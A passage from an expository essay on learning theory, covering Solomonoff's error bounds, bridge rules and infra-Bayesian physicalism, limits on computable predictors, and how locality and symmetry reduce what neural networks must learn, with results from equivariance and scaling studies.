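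However, the errors need not all come in the first 35 seconds. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the errors still to come are bounded roughly by the complexity of the source given the data so far, plus a correction. An agent whose data include a good physics textbook should therefore make few further errors about physics.

### What the bound leaves out

The k in the bound is the complexity of everything that shapes the data, including parts the agent doesn't care about. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic source of films is extremely complex, so Solomonoff's bound is too large to be useful. They prove that if the rule gives yes-or-no answers and runs within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the answers is at most a polynomial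 in the rule's complexity, however complex the films are.

A weaker result holds for patterns in general, such as a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it and the rest are arbitrary. The squared errors on the predictable bits still have a finite total, but the bound on that total at least doubles with each bit of the pattern's program. For a pattern with a 20-bit program, the bound is already in the millions, and nobody knows whether a much lower one is possible. For some patterns, the unsquared errors add up to infinity.

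The laws of physics fix only some features of what an agent sees. The rest depends on details such as where each stone and tree happens to be. A universalist can treat those details as chance, which adds nothing to the program's length, but then the probabilities have to be right.

The bound doesn't account for computing time. The figure of 3,466 concerns how much data Solomonoff's predictor needs, however long each prediction takes. The predictor depends on the output of every program, which no computer can determine in general.

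The bound also ignores the value of actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types the right password. A 20-bit password adds about 20 bits to the complexity of the world, and so only about 7 to the bound on squared error. The agent soon learns to expect failure, and it correctly predicts the result of hundreds of thousands of attempts in a row. But if it has no clue to the password, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average to get the reward, and each further bit doubles that number.

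In the two-button case, the agent can't even try again. It might predict everything perfectly until it presses the wrong button, and a single error adds at most 1 to the total.

### Where the observer is

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, made a quick guess at k for our world. He thought that a program for gravity and the standard model, the accepted theory of particles and the other forces, would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes (160,000 bits). The shortest possible program might be a tenth as long (16,000 bits). The bound on squared error would be about 55,000 for the longer program and 5,500 for the shorter one.

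But the laws alone don't determine what a particular observer sees. Hutter illustrates this by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on. A short program can print this string, and every finite pattern of bits occurs in it somewhere, including a complete recording of our universe. The string is useless as a theory of everything, because specifying the recording's position takes about as many bits as the recording itself. Hutter therefore compares theories by the total length of their laws, their initial conditions and a description of where the observer is.

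Locating an observer in our universe seems to take few bits. Hutter estimates that it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars there have ever been, 3 to pick out the Earth from eight planets, and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion. These 111 bits add about 38 to the bound. Because so few bits are needed, astronomers were right to move the Earth away from the centre. They had to specify which planet we are on and convert between coordinates, but their model of how the planets move became much simpler.

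But an index number for a person doesn't specify how to compute what that person sees from facts about particles. Hutter's formal definition includes a program that does this, but his 111 bits don't include its length. Kosoy and Appel (2021) call this missing part a bridge rule in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. For a robot, it must translate quantum fields into camera pixel values, and translate motor commands back into quantum fields. They think the bridge rule probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If it took 200,000 bits, it would add about 69,000 to the bound.

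A universalist can answer that even this much learning is acceptable, because the amount is fixed and a camera supplies data very quickly. Kosoy and Appel anticipate this reply, pointing out that practical algorithms can make far more than one mistake per bit, as the password game shows, and that rare mistakes can be important. They also argue that this doesn't fit the reason for using a simplicity prior. People use one because they expect the world to follow simple laws, but most of what this agent has to learn would be the bridge rule, which isn't simple.

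### Judging laws from outside

The bridge rule also distorts which hypotheses seem plausible. In her interview with AXRP, Kosoy imagined that someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. An agent that describes the world in terms of its own pixels can consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, when a constant of nature changes. Such an agent can express this condition very easily. If the condition makes the hypothesis 10 bits longer, the agent initially gives it about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, and nothing the agent sees before the towel lands can change that ratio.

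A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, because it requires a law of nature that singles out one camera in the universe and defines its pixels in terms of particles. If specifying the camera and its pixels takes 1,000 bits, the hypothesis should have 2^(−1,000) times the weight of ordinary physics.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt to make an agent judge hypotheses as a physicist does. Each hypothesis describes a universe from the outside, and no observer has a special place in it. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in that universe where the code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. This search replaces the bridge rule that a hypothesis about the laws would otherwise need, so simple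 laws count as simple even when an observer's view of them is complicated.

This requires a test of whether a universe runs a given program. Roughly, it does if the physical facts depend on the program's output. For example, a calculator that shows the hundredth digit of pi counts as running a program that computes that digit, because if the digit had been different, the display would have been too. The test makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the output. Kosoy and Appel found that with ordinary probabilities, nearly every program counts as running everywhere, so they use sets of probability distributions instead.

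The approach also lets an agent treat evolution as evidence about its world. A theory can become more credible by explaining how the agent came to exist. AIXI can't reason like this, because its hypotheses begin with its first observation.

Kosoy and Appel had not yet used the theory to prove better regret bounds. In the original version, an agent could never prefer a universe that runs fewer computations, so the destruction of everything was always the worst possible outcome, although people can easily imagine worse. Kosoy considered this the strongest objection to the theory. A later version removes the restriction.

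Infra-Bayesian physicalism falls between the two sides of the main dispute. It assumes a world whose laws give the observer no special role, but it does not specify those laws, so the same theory would apply in a universe with different physics.

### Predictors that a computer can run

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asked whether a computable predictor could be nearly as general as Solomonoff's. He counted a predictor as able to learn a sequence if it stops making mistakes about it, however long that takes. He proved that a computable predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must have a complexity of at least about n bits.

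The proof uses a program that runs any given computable predictor and always outputs the opposite of what it predicts, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. The program contains only the predictor and an instruction to flip its answers, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor therefore fails on some sequence that a program of about 1,000 bits can generate. If a predictor can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to 10,000 bits, the program that defeats it must be longer than 10,000 bits, so the predictor itself must be at least about 10,000 bits long.

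Random guesses don't help much, because the program can choose whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability, which leaves the predictor no better than chance. Legg adds that the same result holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. A rival with a copy of the predictor could produce the sequence, so it isn't especially exotic.

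Predictors that reach this limit exist. Legg's example uses about n bits to store the number of programs up to n bits long that never stop producing output. It runs all programs up to that length in parallel, waits until that many of them have produced enough output, and then predicts using one whose output matches the data. For n = 16,000, the lower of Hutter's guesses for our physics, the predictor would have to run about 2^16,001 programs.

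So a computable learner that is sure to learn any world as simple as ours must contain about as much information as our physics does. That information needn't be about physics. In Legg's example, it is a count of programs. But the theorem rules out a short computable algorithm that matches the universal prior in learning everything of moderate complexity.

A short algorithm might still learn our world and fail in others. Legg shows that simple predictors can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that looks for repetition will learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a trillion random bits. Designers of computable learners therefore have a choice about which worlds their learners should predict well, which gives some support to a theory that specifies which worlds matter.

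### No such argument for bounded agents

As Taylor remarked to Kosoy, the argument from simple physics has no known counterpart for bounded agents. Kosoy's later work helps explain why one is hard to find.

A short program can take a very long time to run. Hutter says his ten-page program would simulate the universe very inefficiently. A bounded agent that had this program from birth still couldn't use it to tell whether a cup is about to fall off a table. It would need rules about cups, and simple fundamental laws don't guarantee that those rules are short or easy to find.

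The first step in the proof of Solomonoff's bound also fails, because it requires the true source to have some weight in the mixture. If that weight is zero, the bound is infinite. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an agent with limited computing power usually has to restrict itself to hypotheses that it can simulate. It can't simulate the real world, which contains the agent itself and much else, including other agents that may be trying to predict what the agent does.

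One response is to keep the universal prior but limit how long its programs may run. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this typically gives an agent that is computable in principle but still needs far too much computation. Kosoy also lists priors under which an agent can do nearly as well as possible with a realistic amount of computation. The simplest covers worlds with few states, where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. These priors assume that there are no traps, most of them don't favor simple hypotheses, and they are too limited to describe the real world. So none of the priors discussed here both reflects the universalists' argument and is practical to compute with. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made the related claim that inferring the world's structure is infeasible.

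A proof that our physical laws have a short program would not by itself show that a brain or a computer could learn them. This is the most serious gap in the universalist reply. The gap doesn't prove that a bounded agent needs physics in its prior, since some other assumption might make learning feasible.

### The 2009 dispute over guarantees that arrive too late

Commenters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, argued over much of this in 2009. One said that a method designed to do well in every computable world must do much worse in our world than a method designed for it. Others replied that Solomonoff's method does well wherever any computable regularity exists. One defender thought that anyone who could carry out the method would almost immediately be as clever as a human baby.

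The defenders' best argument was about data compression. Suppose colonists leaving for Alpha Centauri must agree with Earth beforehand on a format for sending back an archive about their new world. Thinking hard about what the data will look like is worthwhile for a small archive but hardly matters for a very large one, because the colonists can find a good format after they arrive and describe it at the start of the message. If the description takes a megabyte and the archive a terabyte, the description lengthens the message by one part in a million. Similarly, a method made for Earth can beat the universal one by at most the length of its own program.

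The critic answered that the colonists have to find the good format first. An exhaustive search for the best one would outlast both stars. A practical approximation must skip most possible programs, and it needs knowledge of the world from somewhere else to skip the right ones. In the critic's view, the method is then no longer universal, and people learned even the preference for simplicity from experience of this universe.

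A defender objected that nobody had ruled out good general approximations. Another said that it makes no sense to ask how fast Solomonoff's method is, because it defines the right predictions but is not a procedure for finding them.

The two sides were largely measuring different things, one the amount of data and the other computing time. The Alpha Centauri argument is correct about the data, and it is essentially step 2 of the proof of Solomonoff's bound. The critic was right that this doesn't settle how much computing time is needed, but also assumed that any shortcut must be narrow, which is doubtful. Neural networks have since learned a great deal in a feasible time, although nobody built the laws of physics into them.

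### Deriving physics from the prior

The universalist reply assumes that our physics is simple. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (2022) argues that there is no a priori reason why it should be, and proposes accepting simplicity as a basic guide for finding laws. A few researchers have instead tried to derive the simplicity of physics from algorithmic probability.

Hutter derives Occam's razor from the assumption that every computable universe exists and that ours is a random one, with every program up to some maximum length equally likely to have produced it. Adding useless bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does. If the maximum is 100 bits, a universe with a 10-bit program has about 2⁹⁰ padded versions, while one with a 30-bit program has about 2⁷⁰. Observers who can't yet tell which of the two they are in should then think the simpler one about a million times as likely.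 This justifies Occam's razor only for someone who accepts that all these universes exist and that we are in a random one.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber makes the weaker assumption that the history of our universe is a random sample from a probability distribution that a finite program can describe. The program may run forever and correct its earlier output, as long as it changes each part only finitely often. From this he proves that any universe without a short description has a low probability.

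He also considers the speed prior, a distribution that favours universes that are quick to compute. Its extra postulate is that universes have a combined probability of 1/t if the fastest general method for computing everything can't produce them within time t. Our universe therefore has a probability of at most 2^(−n) of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far. Since it is about 14 billion years old, it has at most about one chance in a thousand of lasting another 14 trillion. Under this prior, events that look random, such as radioactive decay, must also follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program can generate. Nobody has found such a pattern, and if the decays are truly random, the speed prior is wrong about our universe.

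Müller starts with an observer rather than a universe. He describes the observer at each moment by a string of bits that encodes everything it sees, knows and remembers. A bat in a cave, for example, has one string now and will have another a moment later. He postulates that the next string is random, with the probabilities that Solomonoff's prior assigns given all the earlier strings. He postulates nothing else, so nothing rules out a huge golden rock suddenly appearing in front of the bat.

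The rock is possible but very unlikely. If the bat's experiences have fitted a simple law for a long time, Solomonoff's prior gives most probability to experiences that continue to fit it. The bat will therefore probably go on seeing what looks like a stable external world with simple, computable laws. Müller proves results of this kind in a longer companion paper, and he expects agreement between different observers to follow too. He thinks the theory could also give probabilities where ordinary physics gives none, such as for what a person would experience after a computer began to simulate their brain.

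Müller's theory still makes the large assumption that algorithmic probability governs experience. It also depends partly on the choice of universal machine. Müller shows that it is the same for every machine in a certain infinite set, but using the theory requires accepting that set.

If one of these proposals is right, the universal prior is more fundamental than physics, and it would be odd to add physics to a definition of intelligence as a separate assumption. But none of them makes the laws easier for a bounded agent to learn. They also explain simplicity better than they explain some other features on Taylor's list. For example, a preference for short programs doesn't by itself favour worlds where causes act locally. Newton's law of gravity has a very short program, yet under it every body pulls on every other instantly at any distance.

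## How symmetry and locality reduce what must be learned

A preference for short programs doesn't by itself favour worlds where causes act locally, so locality would have to be a separate assumption. A small artificial world shows how much less a learner has to learn under that assumption, and how much less still if the same rule also holds everywhere.

### A ring of 100 cells

Suppose a learner watches a ring of 100 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step, all the cells update at once according to a fixed rule, which the learner has to work out.

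If the rule can be anything, it amounts to a table that gives the next state of the whole ring for each of its 2^100 possible states. Each entry takes 100 bits, so the table has 100 × 2^100 bits, or about 10^32. A learner can't infer any entry from the others, so even if it saw a billion new states every second, it would need 40 trillion years to fill in the table.

Now suppose the rule is local, so that each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, from 000 to 111, so a table of 8 bits describes what one cell does, and 800 bits describe the whole ring of 100 cells. If the rule also has translation symmetry, shifting everything along the ring doesn't change it, so all the cells share one table and the rule takes 8 bits. If it has mirror symmetry too, swapping left and right doesn't change it. The patterns 001 and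 100 must then lead to the same result, and so must 011 and 110, which leaves 6 bits.

| What the learner assumes | Bits needed to specify the rule | Random states needed to learn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 × 2^100 | All 2^100 |
| Locality | 800 | About 85 |
| Locality and translation symmetry | 8 | Usually 1 |
| Locality, translation and mirror symmetry | 6 | Usually 1 |

The last column assumes that someone resets the ring to a random state before each step. With locality alone, each step shows how each cell responds to one of its eight patterns, so it takes about 85 steps to have a 99% chance of completing every cell's table. With translation symmetry, all the cells share one table, so a single step gives 100 examples of it and has about a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of including all eight patterns.

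Most of the reduction comes from locality. With translation symmetry alone, the cells would share one table, but it would still need an entry for each of the 2^100 states, so the total number of entries would fall only by a factor of 100.

### What the universal prior already provides

There are 256 rules that are both local and the same everywhere, and all of them have short programs. Suppose that on some universal machine it takes 100 bits to program a loop that visits every cell and looks up its next value in a table. The table takes another 8 bits, so each rule has a 108-bit program. Solomonoff's bound then limits the total squared error of a predictor that uses the universal prior to about 37, compared with about 3 for a learner that knows from the start that the rule is one of the 256. These limits allow about 150 and 11 fifty-fifty guesses, respectively, about outcomes that the rule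 fully determines. The ring produces 100 bits at every step, so assuming locality and symmetry explicitly saves only a step or two of data.

The explicit assumption greatly shortens the search. There are 2^108 programs of 108 bits, and a computer that tested a trillion per second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. A learner with the assumption has only 256 tables to consider and can usually identify the right one from a single step.

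An engineer could get the same saving by building the loop into the universal machine, but that makes the same assumption in the choice of machine. The universal prior does have the advantage of covering more rules. For example, the rule "every cell becomes 1 if the ring holds an odd number of ones" has a short program and treats all cells alike, but it isn't local, so a learner restricted to local rules can never learn it.

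### From the laws of physics to small networks

Most practical learners adjust the parameters of a neural network instead of searching through programs, so they can learn a rule only if a network of manageable size can represent it. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) asked why this is so often possible. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades. A function that gives the probability that an image shows a cat could, in principle, need a separate number for each of them, yet networks with only thousands or millions of parameters estimate this probability quite well.

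They answer that physics produces only a tiny fraction of all conceivable functions, and that small networks can represent roughly the same set. The argument starts by using Bayes' theorem to derive the probability that an image shows a cat from the probability that a cat would produce that image. The second probability tends to be simpler because it describes a physical process. Its negative logarithm corresponds to energy in statistical physics, where improbable states have high energy.

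Energy formulas in physics are usually polynomials of degree two to four. The standard model of particle physics has degree four, and the usual approximations for fluids, magnets and electromagnetism have degree four or less. Each term in a low-degree polynomial multiplies only a few quantities together, which keeps the number of terms manageable.

Locality and symmetry then remove most of the remaining terms. Lin and colleagues consider a microphone that records the air pressure at n successive moments. A general formula of degree two has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or 5,151 for 100 moments. Lin and colleagues count 2n coefficients, or 200, if each pressure interacts only with the ones just before and after it, and 3 if the formula is also the same at all times. These two counts seem to leave out the terms that contain a single pressure; including them would give 300 and 4. In the same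 way, locality, symmetry and low degree together reduce the standard model to 32 parameters.

A network can evaluate such formulas with few neurons because four are enough to multiply two numbers. A neuron multiplies each input by a parameter, adds the results, and applies a fixed curve to the total. Any smooth curve that isn't a straight line looks like a parabola over a short enough stretch, and (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. Combining four copies of the curve therefore closely approximates u × v for small inputs, and rescaling extends this to larger ones. A polynomial is made of sums and products, so the network needs slightly more than four neurons for each multiplication.

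The argument for *deep* networks, which have many layers, also relies on hierarchy, because many datasets come from a chain of simple steps. In one example from Lin and colleagues, about ten numbers describe the universe as a whole. They determine about 10⁴ numbers that describe how uneven the early universe was, and these lead to a map of ancient radiation with 10⁸ numbers and eventually to 10¹² telescope measurements. Lin and colleagues prove that someone can work back up such a chain one step at a time without losing any more information. A deep network can therefore have one small part for each step. Depth can also greatly reduce the number of neurons needed. Multiplying 20 numbers with a single hidden layer takes at least 2^20 neurons, about a million, but multiplying them in pairs takes 19 multiplications, or about 76 neurons.

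Lin and colleagues point out that this could fail if someone discards some of the variables or records only scrambled combinations of them, which usually makes a simple formula complicated. Locality also has to be checked separately for each application. For drawings, text and music, they expect only that the formulas are more like those of natural data than like random functions. This is a much weaker claim than the one about microphones, and the difference matters because language models learn mainly from text.

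The argument also covers which networks exist, but not how training finds them. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) criticises it for this, arguing that the interesting question is how networks find functions that recognise things like dogs from pixels, and that a low polynomial degree doesn't pick out those functions. The objection limits what Lin and colleagues have explained but doesn't refute their counts, which still matter because a network must be able to represent a function before training can find it.

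### What a symmetry is worth in data

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved how much data a known symmetry saves. Their theorem is about kernel regression, a method that predicts a new case from its similarity to each training example. Apart from constant factors, the error is

(σ² × volume ÷ n)^(s ÷ (s + d/2))

- n is the number of training examples, and σ² measures the noise in their labels.
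- s measures how smooth the true function is.
- The volume and d are the size and dimension of the space of possible inputs, when all symmetric versions of an input count as one.

A finite symmetry group divides the volume by the number of symmetries, which has the same effect as multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Suppose the cells of the ring hold continuous values, since the theorem needs a smooth space, and the learner has to predict something that shifts and reflections don't affect. There are 100 shifts, each with or without a reflection, which makes 200 symmetries, so a learner that uses them does as well with 1,000 examples as it would with 200,000 if it ignored them.

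A continuous group, such as all rotations about an axis, can also reduce the dimension d, and the benefit grows with the amount of data. If a planet's temperature depends only on latitude, a learner that uses this symmetry has to deal with only one dimension instead of the surface's two. If s is 2, cutting the error to a hundredth takes 1,000 times as much data without the symmetry and about 316 times as much with it.

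Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Neural networks behave like kernel methods only in certain regimes, so for most networks the theorem is only a guide. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had already found the gain for finite groups, in a narrower setting, and noted that the gain can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, 30 interchangeable atoms have about 10^32 possible orderings.

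A result closer to the ring comes from Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. Their artificial images consist of k patches with d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a faint signal, and everything else is noise. The learner must say whether the signal is positive or negative. Lahoti and colleagues compared three kinds of network:

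- A fully connected network, which has no built-in structure, needs at least about k²d examples.
- A locally connected network, which looks at each patch separately, needs at most about k(k + d).
- A convolutional network, which also uses the same parameters for every patch, needs about k + d.

With 100 patches of 10 numbers, these come to 100,000, 11,000 and 110, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Lahoti and colleagues explain that the fully connected network must find the patches and then learn the signal again for each one. The theorem applies to gradient descent, the usual training method, and to other methods that treat all directions in the data alike. An unrestricted learning method could make a fully connected network imitate a convolutional one.

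The value of each assumption depends on the task. *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks* (2020) found that locality was enough for detecting local patterns, and that sharing parameters added no benefit. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (Behboodi and Cesa, 2024) showed that some ways of sharing parameters give similar guarantees even when they don't respect the symmetry. Some of the benefit usually credited to symmetry may therefore come from having fewer parameters to learn.

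*Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) tried to separate the benefit of building the right symmetry into a network from the benefit of simply restricting the network. The task was to classify points in a flat ring whose colours alternate like petals, so that the pattern looks the same after each of n rotations. One network averaged its answers over the n correct rotations. Another averaged over the same number of rotations by the wrong angle, and it did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry. The benefit in this task therefore came from the right symmetry, not just from the restriction.

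Adly also measured how the saving grows with n. In theory, it should be proportional to n (an exponent of 1). The estimated exponent was 1.28, but the more conservative error range ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps was inconclusive. The study is small and exploratory, and its result about the wrong symmetry is much better supported than its estimate of the saving.

### Networks with and without built-in symmetry

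A network is *equivariant* if applying a symmetry to its input changes its output in the same way. Rotating a molecule, for example, also rotates the forces that an equivariant network predicts for its atoms. The main alternative is data augmentation, where engineers train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data and let it learn the symmetry. Augmentation is much easier to program and avoids special mathematical operations that run slowly on current chips.

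Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on simulated collisions of solid objects. The networks had to predict where the three to ten objects in each scene would be a moment later. Both networks were transformers, the design behind most language models, but one was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Training budgets ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.

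At every compute budget, the equivariant network's error was about half that of the ordinary network. At the rate it was improving, the ordinary network would have needed about 13 times as much computation to catch up. The equivariant network also did much better with few training examples, but data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary network made thousands of passes through the data.

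Brehmer and colleagues compared the networks by counting arithmetic operations, but networks with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in actual training time, so the ordinary network's simpler operations might offset much of its disadvantage. The ordinary network also had some physics built in, since both networks treated the order of the inputs as irrelevant and moved each object as a rigid whole.

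The largest recent study of how symmetry affects scaling found a bigger advantage. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks of four designs on 34 million molecular structures to predict energies and the forces on atoms. The error fell as a power of the computation used in all four designs, but the exponents differed.

| Design | Exponent for computation | Reduction in error from 10 times the computation | Computation needed to halve the error |
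| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No built-in rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 28% | 132 times as much |
| Equivariant, simple vectors | 0.173 | 33% | 55 times |
| Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% | 15 times |
| Equivariant, more detailed geometry | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6 times |

If these trends continued, the gap would keep growing with scale. Augmentation didn't close the gap. When the networks trained repeatedly on a small part of the data, it prevented overfitting but left the exponent at about 0.14. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh concluded that engineers should not rely on a network to discover basic symmetries.

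The table supports the narrower conclusion that most of the improvement must come from how the designs represent geometry, not from symmetry itself. The last three designs all respect rotations, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem also supports this conclusion. A molecule with 30 atoms has 90 coordinates, and rotation symmetry removes only three dimensions. With s at 50, that would raise the exponent for data from 0.526 to 0.535. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured a rise from 0.31 to 0.75, and they note that the rotation group is too small to explain it.

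Their networks were also small enough to fit on a single 40 GB chip, and the one without symmetry had a basic design because ordinary transformers were unstable on this task. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) got a transformer-based design without rotation symmetry to work at a much larger scale. Their largest model, with 730 million parameters, scored 0.924 on a standard test of finding stable materials. The best equivariant model, which has the same design as the one in the last row of the table, scored 0.925. The 730-million-parameter model also had the lowest error in predicting how crystals vibrate.

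On seven sets of molecules, a version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than competing equivariant models on all seven and lower force errors on five. Bigi and colleagues trained it on the molecules for three times as many passes through the data as the best competing model, but they estimated that the total computation was about the same because each pass took less. For the materials test, they also averaged the model's predictions over a grid of rotations, which restores some of the symmetry, but this made a significant difference to only one of the measures.

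These results show that a good network without rotation symmetry can match the best equivariant ones. The trends in the table could still be right, because Bigi and colleagues compared finished models and didn't measure how error fell as computation increased.

#### Which symmetries engineers keep

The model from Bigi and colleagues still has a great deal of physics built in: locality, translation symmetry, and the interchangeability of identical atoms. They explain the choice by estimating how many altered copies of a structure a network would have to see to learn each symmetry, assuming that differences of about 0.1 ångström (a hundred-billionth of a metre) matter.

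| Symmetry | Copies needed | Built in? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 10^32 | Yes |
| Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | About 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Rotations | About 20,000 | No |
| Inversion through a point | 2 | No |

Engineers can leave rotations to training because a network can learn them with a practical amount of training. No network could learn by brute force that atoms are interchangeable, so nearly all designs build this in. Shifts are also hard to learn because, outside a repeating crystal, a structure can move any distance, and a network trained on one range of positions wouldn't work on another. A local design avoids this problem by using only the positions of atoms relative to their neighbours.

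Energy conservation is another physical law that engineers can build in or leave out. A network that predicts forces directly, instead of deriving them from an energy, runs two to three times faster but may create energy from nothing in a simulation. Bigi and colleagues found that such networks often do worse in practice than energy-conserving ones with equally low test errors. They recommend training without the law first, which is quicker, and then adding it.

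Protein research has also moved away from built-in rotation symmetry. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a shift towards augmentation, most visibly between AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's systems for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold 3 dropped the equivariant design of AlphaFold 2. *ProteinAE* (2025) describes a model without equivariance that set a record for reconstructing protein structures. *Fast Organic Crystal Structure Prediction with Unit Cell Flow Matching* (2026) describes a crystal model with 350 million parameters that learns its symmetries by augmentation.

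The decision whether to build in symmetry may depend as much on convenience as on accuracy. *Zatom-1* (2026) first built a model of molecules and materials without rotation symmetry, then tested an equivariant version of the same transformer on molecules. The equivariant version learned faster and scored higher. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) reports that an ordinary transformer with added symmetry constraints outperformed a specialised equivariant design, so equivariance no longer requires a specialised architecture.

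Some of the remaining advantage of equivariant networks may come from limited training time. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), they stayed ahead of networks trained on augmented data even on the largest datasets, but all the networks had trained for the same number of passes. When one run continued far beyond that, the error of the augmented networks seemed to approach that of the equivariant ones, though closing the gap completely would take an extremely long time.

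Networks can learn a symmetry even without data augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports that networks trained on turbulent flow respected rotational symmetry better as the number of examples grew. The effect was stronger in the middle of a channel than near its walls, which makes sense because a wall makes some directions physically different from others. The turbulent flow already contained similar patterns in different orientations, so rotated copies did not have to be added. This supports Legg and Hutter's view that an agent can learn physics from experience, but only for symmetries that appear often enough in the data.

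### Does efficient computation already supply the structure?

Tomaso Poggio of MIT has proposed a more general reason why networks can learn about the world. He argues that the structure that helps them comes from computation and has little to do with the particular laws of our universe.

The central idea is compositional sparsity. *Position* (2025) defines a function as compositionally sparse if it is a combination of simple parts that each depend on only a few variables, where the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n² or n³, in the number of inputs. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, proves that every efficiently computable function has this form:

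1. If a function is efficiently computable, a Turing machine can compute it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of bits.
2. At each step, the machine looks at only a fixed number of symbols and its own internal state.
3. Laying out all the steps one after another gives a circuit in which each part has at most three inputs.
4. A small neural network of fixed size can imitate each part, so a network of polynomial size can imitate the whole circuit.

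The theorem also covers nonlocal functions. Checking whether the ring holds an odd number of ones, for example, takes only 99 parts, each of which compares two bits. A universe with long-distance laws could still be compositionally sparse if its laws were quick to compute. *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence* (Poggio and Gabrieli, 2026) calls compositional sparsity a necessary consequence of efficient computability. If the paper is right that this sparsity also explains learning, a theory of intelligence could do without physics.

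The ring example partly supports this. Suppose each cell depends on three cells that could be anywhere in the ring. There are 161,700 ways to choose three cells from 100, so specifying the three takes about 17 bits, and the table takes 8 more. The whole ring then takes about 2,530 bits, which is more than the 800 bits for a local rule but far less than 10^32. Most of the saving that locality seemed to provide comes from having few inputs, wherever they are. A computer can also easily find the right three cells by trying all 161,700 combinations for each cell.

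That search works because the learner sees the output of every part. In most circuits, it sees only the inputs and the final result, so it can't test the parts one at a time. Encryption is an extreme case. A practical cipher scrambles a message with a secret key and must be quick to compute, so by Poggio's theorem it is compositionally sparse, and a fairly small network can represent it. But a learner that could work out the scrambling from examples would have broken the cipher. Lin and colleagues remark that cryptographers aim for patterns that look random precisely to defeat attempts to find structure.

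Efficient computability guarantees that a suitable network exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. Solomonoff's bound has the same gap, because a learner with limited computation cannot always work out what the data determine.

Poggio has a theorem about learning, but it assumes training data that record the result of every part of the computation, like giving a student every line of the worked solutions as well as the answers. That assumption may fit a language model that trains on step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't fit an animal that sees only what happens in front of it.

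Poggio and Gabrieli recognise this gap and add a second principle, which they call genericity. They conjecture that the functions worth learning have strong low-order components, so that simple relationships already reveal part of the answer, and that these functions don't depend on a special choice of origin. Genericity would exclude the odd-or-even rule, because someone who knows 99 of the 100 cells still has only an even chance of guessing the result. It would presumably exclude good ciphers too.

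The strong low-order components resemble the low-degree energy formulas of Lin and colleagues, and the indifference to the choice of origin resembles translation symmetry. Once Poggio's account has to explain learning as well as representation, it depends on regularities much like the ones physicists find in nature.

There is also some doubt whether real problems are compositionally sparse in a useful sense. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) questions whether that assumption is realistic, and quotes an earlier conjecture by Poggio and others that the wiring of the human cortex imposes this structure on how people describe the world. If so, the structure might belong to the descriptions and not to the things described. The theorem doesn't remove the doubt, because a polynomial number of parts can be very large. With 100 inputs,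 n¹⁰ parts would be 10²⁰, far too many for any network.

The proof even starts from a kind of locality, because a Turing machine works on the symbols near its current position. Its rule is also the same at all places and times, as in the ring. But the machine can carry information from one end of its tape to the other, so the functions it computes needn't be local.

Poggio's argument works better against the idea that a learner needs our particular laws. The ring has no gravity, electrons or energy, yet locality and symmetry make its rule learnable from a single step. Universes with quite different laws could also have locality and symmetry, and a prior that favoured these features would help an agent in all of them.

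## Definitions of intelligence tied to a particular physical world

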